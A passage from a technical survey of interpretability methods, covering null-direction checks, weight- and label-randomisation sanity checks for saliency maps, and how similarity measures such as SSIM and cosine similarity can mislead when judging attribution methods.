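All three null clusters had a ratio above 1 and a positive steering score. Every real cluster also had a ratio above 1, and every one that qualified for steering had a positive score, so the first two tests would have looked encouraging without the null clusters. Only one real cluster had a higher steering score than the best null.

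Levinson relies mainly on the last test, which checks whether the mixture contains information that no single feature has. According to one table caption, a null cluster passed part of this test, but the table's figures and the text show that none did. Five real clusters passed, but with so few nulls this is weak evidence. If the labels "real" and "null" were assigned to the 16 clusters at random, all five that passed would be real 29% of the time. The paper's very small p-values come from comparing 50 tokens within a cluster, so they don't account for the small number of null clusters.

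The test may also have been harder for the null clusters. They contained 17, 47 and 51 features, while the real ones had between 4 and 26. For each token, the mixture had to beat the best single feature in the cluster, and a larger cluster has more chances to contain a good one. A fairer comparison would use many more null clusters, matched in size to the real ones after screening.

### Why a readable label doesn't validate a map

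Levinson also had language models label the corners of each cluster. The only cluster with a high-confidence label, which distinguished instructions, promotional text and metadata, failed the mixture test. The cluster that passed that test most clearly had a low-confidence label.

Labels can each sound reasonable and still disagree about the same features. The cluster with the best steering score appeared to represent grammatical person, with corners for third, first and second person. But almost all the activation at the third-person corner came from a feature that another system had labelled as programming terms. At the first-person corner, the dominant feature's label was charitable donations.

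A label usually summarises the texts in which a direction is most active. An attribution map has to show which tokens raised the activation in one text. The map could therefore be wrong even when the label is right, for example if the method ignores its target or the first token dominates. People can also find patterns in almost any collection of texts. In the study of feature superposition mentioned earlier, annotators found patterns about as often for random directions as for single coordinates.

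The name of a fitted direction can also be misleading. Palit and colleagues found that the most common feature in their sentiment graphs responded almost equally to positive and negative reviews, so it probably recognised film reviews in general. A feature in the truthfulness graphs responded to place names, and the training data included true and false statements about cities. For Gemma-2-2B, their "reasoning" direction had a negative score on every test text, so those graphs show what made the model's activation point away from that direction.

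A tester can check a label by using it to predict the map for a new text. A judge who hasn't seen the map marks the tokens that should score highly according to the label, and the tester measures how much attribution falls on them. The same system should also label the null directions, using the texts that activate each one most, and the tester should repeat the test with those labels. If the null directions' maps match their labels just as well, the original label's match is no evidence that it describes something the model learned.

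## Randomising the model or its training labels

Unlike the null checks described so far, which keep the network fixed and change the direction, two older tests keep the image and the target fixed and replace the network with one that has learned nothing useful about the task. Julius Adebayo and colleagues introduced both tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* after noticing that an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no neural network, produces pictures very similar to some attribution maps. Someone who judges maps by eye could therefore accept the filter's output as an explanation of a network that played no part in producing it.

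### The two tests

The model randomisation test replaces trained weights with random numbers and compares the maps before and after. It has three versions:

- Full randomisation replaces all the weights at once.
- Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works down towards the input, with a new map after each step.
- Independent randomisation replaces the weights of a single layer and leaves all the others as they were.

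If a method's maps hardly change, it can't help anyone debug the network, because debugging means finding out what the weights have learned.

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. These labels were unrelated to the images, so the network could only memorise them, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. The researchers then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

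They ran the weight test on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps. They ran both tests on small networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

They compared maps using four measures. The first two are Spearman's rank correlations, one on signed scores and one on absolute values, which measure how similarly two maps rank the pixels by score. The third is the structural similarity index (SSIM), as in the random-logit test. The fourth is the correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which summarise the directions of the edges in each small block. As a baseline for no resemblance, they also compared maps for 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.005 of zero.

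### Which maps changed

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed and became more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs changed, but the object's outline stayed | Signs changed, but the digit stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but still positive over most of the digit |

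Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed the weight test. Guided backpropagation produced virtually indistinguishable maps for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and for a copy with all its weights randomised. A doctor who used such a map to check an age estimate would learn nothing about how the network had reached it.

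Grad-CAM's good result depends on the similarity measure. Measured by SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's did. Grad-CAM maps are smooth, and two smooth maps can score high on SSIM even when their bright regions differ.

The label test on MNIST is also hard to interpret. A network that memorises random labels still has to tell the images apart, and only the digits differ, since the background is always plain black. An accurate map for that network would therefore also fall on or around the digit. If the digit stays visible, the method isn't necessarily wrong, but viewers can't use the map to tell whether the network has learned to recognise digits.

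### Why the outline survives a random top layer

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the scores kept their signs. The rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the correlation of the absolute values stayed well above zero, and the bird in one photograph remained recognisable after several more randomisation steps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) report in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that Sundararajan and Taly used the signed result in a 2018 note to argue that integrated gradients passes the test.

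The algebra for null directions predicts both results. The output layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activations below it. If the tester randomises only that layer, the weights for "bird" become a vector of independent random numbers, which is an isotropic null direction. So the first step of the cascade is the same experiment as a null check in the last hidden layer.

If a method is linear in the direction, the signed scores of a random direction average zero. Its absolute scores tend to be larger at pixels where ‖mᵢ‖, the length of the pixel's contribution vector, is larger. The signed maps are therefore uncorrelated on average, but the same pixels tend to be bright in both absolute maps.

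Someone who has run the cascading test could therefore reuse the maps from its first step as null maps. The usual analysis of the cascade only measures how much the map has changed. A null check would also measure how much attribution falls on the bird in the changed map, and would repeat the randomisation many times to get a distribution.

The two experiments differ once the cascade randomises the hidden layers too. The contribution vectors mᵢ then change, and the map loses the structure the network had learned.

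### When every correct map looks the same

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that guided backpropagation may have failed because of the tasks used to test it. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a random network's map might highlight the digit, as a trained network's map should. The two maps would then be similar even if the method were accurate. Many ImageNet photographs have the same problem, since they show one centred object, which is also what the network has to identify.

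They call this confounding. The task affects both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses, so comparing maps on a single kind of task can't isolate the effect of the weights. They propose including tasks for which the correct map should differ from a random network's.

In one such task, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged pictures. On an intact digit, guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for the trained and random networks. In another task, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the shape, both with 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second.

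They also paired small ImageNet photographs, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and acorn, and the other from a group that included baboon and payphone. The correct answer was always the class from the espresso group. After training, the network was right about 77% of the time. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for this network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network and for one that had not been trained on the pairs.

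These experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on the weights. The evidence is example maps compared by eye, and the paper tests only this method and the plain gradient. The experiments also don't show whether the maps depend on the target. The trained network had learned to ignore baboons whatever the answer was, so a method that shows whatever still activates the upper layers would highlight the espresso for every class. Drawing the map for "acorn" or for a random direction on the same pair would settle this.

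Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that if both methods pass once the task is suitable, the test can't help anyone choose between them.

### Images, text and object detectors

Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that attribution maps are more sensitive to the weights in text than in images. They compared Inception, an image classifier, with BERT, a language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They used integrated gradients both in its usual form and without the input multiplier. On images, maps from the usual form kept much of their SSIM with the original maps as more layers were randomised. On text, the median cosine similarity between the original and new maps was close to zero for both forms.

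Part of this contrast comes from the choice of measure. SSIM compares local patterns in an image, while cosine similarity on text compares signed scores token by token. Signed rank correlations for images fell to about zero after the first randomised layer, much as they did for text.

Their label test gave a similar result. On MNIST, integrated gradients with the multiplier still showed the digit for a network trained on shuffled labels, but the maps looked random without the multiplier. On text, the maps for the networks trained on true and shuffled labels looked quite different.

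They also found that randomisation can make the attribution itself less accurate. They measured infidelity, the error in using a map to predict how the output will respond to small changes in the input. For integrated gradients on Inception, infidelity rose from 2.8 to about 1,200 after they randomised the top group of blocks, and to 12.7 million after the next group. They suggest that random weights make the network's output less smooth, so the gradients become noisy and the integral harder to approximate. Infidelity also grows with the size of the output, so these figures may exaggerate the problem. Some of the change in a map may still be numerical error, which would look like a success in the weight test. They did not find this problem with BERT.

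In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) found larger differences between detectors than between attribution methods. They tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and a smoothed version of each on three detectors, which locate and name objects in a photograph. They scored the maps from the fully randomised detectors by eye on six criteria, such as whether the map still looked like an edge detector's output. Higher scores mean greater sensitivity to the weights.

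| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

The smoothed versions got the same scores as the originals. Guided backpropagation does well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, which makes the method identical to the ordinary gradient. The finding that guided backpropagation fails the weight test therefore holds only for certain architectures.

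On Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern in the maps. These maps scored as fairly similar on SSIM even when the centre of the grid had moved, because the local pattern was the same. The paper's verdicts also depend on the criterion. Faster R-CNN is described as failing in the captions, but in the text all the methods pass because every map changed to some extent. The exact ranking is weak evidence because it is based on 15 images scored by eye.

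### Noise can pass for sensitivity

Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between two tests of attribution methods. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation did worse than gradient methods in the weight-randomisation test, but were much better at finding regions that the network's output depended on. The researchers measured this by blurring the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph, one after another. The comparison used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks.

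They attribute part of the contradiction to SSIM. For two patches A and B, SSIM is the product

(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance and σ_AB the covariance between the patches. C₁ and C₂ are small constants. Unrelated noise has zero covariance, so the second factor is close to zero. A map made of random numbers would therefore get an almost perfect result in the weight test.

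Noise can make a method appear to pass a randomisation check even when its maps don't depend on what the network has learned. Suppose a method ignores the weights and always draws the same pattern, with variance 1, but adds fresh noise with variance n. If the means are equal and we ignore SSIM's constants, the SSIM between two of its maps is 1/(1 + n). The method fails without noise, when SSIM is 1, but appears to pass with n = 9, when SSIM is 0.1. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave somewhat like noise, so gradient methods may get some of their good scores in this way.

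Other measures have the opposite problem and can make unrelated maps look alike. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on a vision transformer with built-in attribution maps, reports that after full randomisation the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the originals. But the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected for two unrelated maps.

Both figures can be right because the maps are smooth and have no negative scores. If two unrelated maps have mean μ and standard deviation σ, their cosine similarity is about μ²/(μ² + σ²), so a standard deviation of about 20% of the mean gives 0.963. The paper concludes that cosine similarity alone is unreliable for such maps.

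*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and compared the resulting maps from SplitLRP, a variant of relevance propagation, with the originals. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG correlation about 0.99, but SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56. A rank correlation of about 1.00 means that the pixels stayed in nearly the same order, so the drop in SSIM probably reflects a change in brightness or contrast. Someone who reported only SSIM could have concluded that the method responds to the upper layers.

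### Why the order of the layers matters

Cascading randomisation begins at the output, so the lower layers stay trained until late in the test. Binder and colleagues argue that accurate maps should keep some of their structure until then. If the trained lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't respond to it either, whether their weights are trained or random. The lake should therefore score near zero both before and after the upper layers are randomised, which makes the two maps more alike.

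Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Their theorem covers a neuron with random weights above two groups of equally many activations, where every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. The chance that the stronger group contributes a positive amount and the weaker group contributes even more is at most about 3%. The same effect makes a random direction highlight parts with long contribution vectors. When they kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest, the maps still highlighted faces, a hat and the outline of a fish, while grass and water stayed dark.

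Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer inside a block with a skip connection in ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The map for the correct class also hardly changed, as it should, because the network was still doing much the same thing. A tester who randomises single layers should therefore report how much both the output and the map changed.

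They recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation changes a method's maps at all. Among methods that pass, a larger change doesn't mean a better explanation. They also suspect that randomising from the bottom up would work better, since it destroys the strong activations at the start.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared top-down and bottom-up randomisation on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. In either order, ImageNet accuracy fell to about 0.1%, the level of guessing, after they randomised a single layer. The maps' SSIM scores dropped faster from the bottom up, and the gaps between methods shrank. Maps from guided backpropagation and positive-only relevance propagation, which had seemed almost unaffected from the top down, changed clearly from the bottom up. The methods' ranking shifted only slightly, however, so layer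 order explains the size of the gaps better than it explains which methods come last.

### Two revised tests

Hedström and colleagues propose two replacements for the cascading test. One, the smooth version, reduces noise in the maps by averaging. The tester adds different random noise to each of 50 copies of the image and averages their maps, once before randomising the weights and once after. The tester then compares the two averages using SSIM.

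In the example with n = 9, averaging 50 maps with independent noise would cut the noise variance to 9/50, or 0.18. SSIM would then rise from 0.1 to 0.85, showing that the method ignores the weights. Gradient noise is not fully independent between similar images, so the effect should be smaller in practice.

On real networks, smoothing raised SSIM most for the gradient methods and hardly affected guided backpropagation or positive-only relevance propagation, as the noise explanation predicts. But the largest gap between methods fell only from 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that smoothing removes accounts for about a tenth of the gap.

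The efficient version does without a similarity measure. The tester draws one map for the trained network and one for a fully randomised copy, and measures the complexity ξ of each. The score is the relative increase:

(ξ(randomised) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

A random network has nothing to explain, so its map should look less organised and the score should be positive. To measure complexity, Hedström and colleagues sort the attribution scores into 100 bins by value and compute the entropy of the share of pixels in each bin. The entropy used earlier to measure concentration is instead computed from each part's share of the attribution.

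The efficient test resembles the expectation that a null direction should give a diffuse map, because in both cases the tester removes what the map is supposed to be about and checks whether the map loses its organisation. We can also apply the formula to a null direction by comparing its map with the concept's map in the same trained network. Here are both entropies, in bits, for the earlier four-part example, with bins narrow enough to separate different values.

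| Map | Entropy of binned values | Entropy of attribution shares |
|---|---|---|
| Concept: (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.81 | 0 |
| Null, one long contribution: (2, ½, −½, ½) | 1.50 | 1.66 |
| Null, equal contributions: (½, ½, −½, ½) | 0.81 | 2 |

With binned values, the null map in the second row scores (1.50 − 0.81)/0.81, an increase of 85%. The null map in the last row is as diffuse as a four-part map can be, but it shows no increase because three of its four values are the same, as in the concept's map. Attribution shares distinguish the two maps, but the formula can't use them here because it would divide by the concept's entropy, which is zero.

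The two entropies agree better on large maps. If thousands of pixels have noisy scores of similar size, the scores fill many bins. If a few pixels have extreme scores, they widen the range, and all the other scores fall into a handful of bins.

It is also more reasonable to expect a diffuse map after full randomisation than for a null direction, because full randomisation removes the learned differences in length between contribution vectors and a null direction does not. Differences due to the image and the architecture remain in both cases.

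None of the ten attribution methods did well on the efficient test, and none was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset. Guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the opposite of the 2018 result. The researchers also included a control that returns uniform random noise. Its entropy should be the same before and after randomisation, so its score should be about zero. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one form of relevance propagation ranked slightly below the control, which suggests that their maps became no more complex after randomisation removed everything the network had learned.

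Hedström and colleagues compared the tests by measuring whether each test's results stay stable under small disturbances to the image or the weights and change under large ones. A perfect test scores 1. They used four sets of attribution methods on each combination of network and dataset, which gave 16 cases. Each of the two revised tests beat the original in 12 cases, and at least one of them beat it in every case. The efficient test's largest advantage was 0.140 (0.740 against 0.600), but many differences were smaller than their standard deviations, and no test scored above 0.74. The efficient test needs only two maps per image, while the smooth test needs 50 for every network it compares.

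### How researchers use the tests now

Recent papers usually run the weight test as one check among several, and they vary in how much of the network they randomise.

In *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025) ran the cascading test on a transformer designed so that each class score is a sum of contributions from individual patches. Its maps have the form v · mᵢ, so randomising the classifier produces exactly the null map derived earlier. Rank and Pearson correlations with the original maps fell below 0.5 and then levelled off. Jeanneret et al. conclude that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the test supports only the weaker claim that the maps depend on the weights.

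*Playing the network backward* runs the cascading test on 565 images, using rank correlation and HOG as measures. It leaves out SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* cites the same criticism but uses SSIM alongside the other two measures, and treats the test as a complementary diagnostic.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reinitialises ten randomly chosen layers and compares the maps. The layers can be anywhere in the network, so the test does not follow a fixed top-down order, but its severity depends on which layers are chosen and how many layers the network has. The paper also shuffles the pixels of the image, which should change the map too.

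*GeoXplain* (2026) applies the test to Aurora, a large weather-forecasting model, randomising it from the output back to the input. It also tests full randomisation on three weather cases with five random seeds each. The maps became less similar to the originals, and their total strength fell almost to zero once the whole model was random. This shows that the maps depend on what Aurora has learned. But a random model whose output barely reacts to its input would give a faint map under almost any gradient method, so the fading is weak evidence about the particular method. The paper describes passing as necessary but not enough to establish scientific validity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* says the same of both 2018 tests in its reporting checklist.

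The weight test suits large pretrained models like Aurora because it requires no training. The label test requires training a second network from scratch until it has memorised its data, which would take far more compute for a model of that size.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, an extended and retitled version of their study of random language models mentioned earlier. Over a wide range of model sizes and several ways of randomising the weights, the autoencoders often reconstructed the activations of random models about as well as those of trained ones. The researchers recommend routinely comparing results with those from a randomised model.

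*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the autoencoder instead of the language model. In one baseline, the directions that the autoencoder uses to rebuild activations are random and stay frozen while the rest of the autoencoder learns to use them, so each feature stands for a null direction. In another baseline, the directions can move only a limited angle from their random starting points. The paper includes this baseline because its authors had observed that trained directions often stay close to where they began.

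### Passing one check and failing the other

Positive-only relevance propagation can pass the weight-randomisation test even when its maps barely depend on the target. Hedström and colleagues report that the maps from every method they tested, including this one, changed to some degree when they randomised the network. Sixt and colleagues found that this method's maps for the correct class and a random class were almost identical.

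The earlier example with two neurons per layer shows how both can be true. Every layer in that example used the matrix [0.8 0.6; 0.2 0.4]. Suppose randomisation replaces this matrix with [0.3 0.5; 0.7 0.5].

| Target | Map with the original weights | Map with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0.752, 0.248) | (0.412, 0.588) |
| Cat | (0.744, 0.256) | (0.420, 0.580) |

The new weights move the brightest spot from one neuron to the other, so the method easily passes the weight test. But the dog and cat maps are nearly the same as each other under either set of weights.

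Integrated gradients scores change with the target, and randomising the output layer is enough to change their signs. But on a white digit with a black baseline, every map has the outline of that digit. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation even when the network has only memorised random labels.

The map can also mislead about a well-trained network. A 3 differs from an 8 mainly on the left side, where the 8 has a stroke and the 3 has only black pixels. A network may rely heavily on those black pixels to recognise a 3, but integrated gradients with a black baseline always gives them a score of zero.
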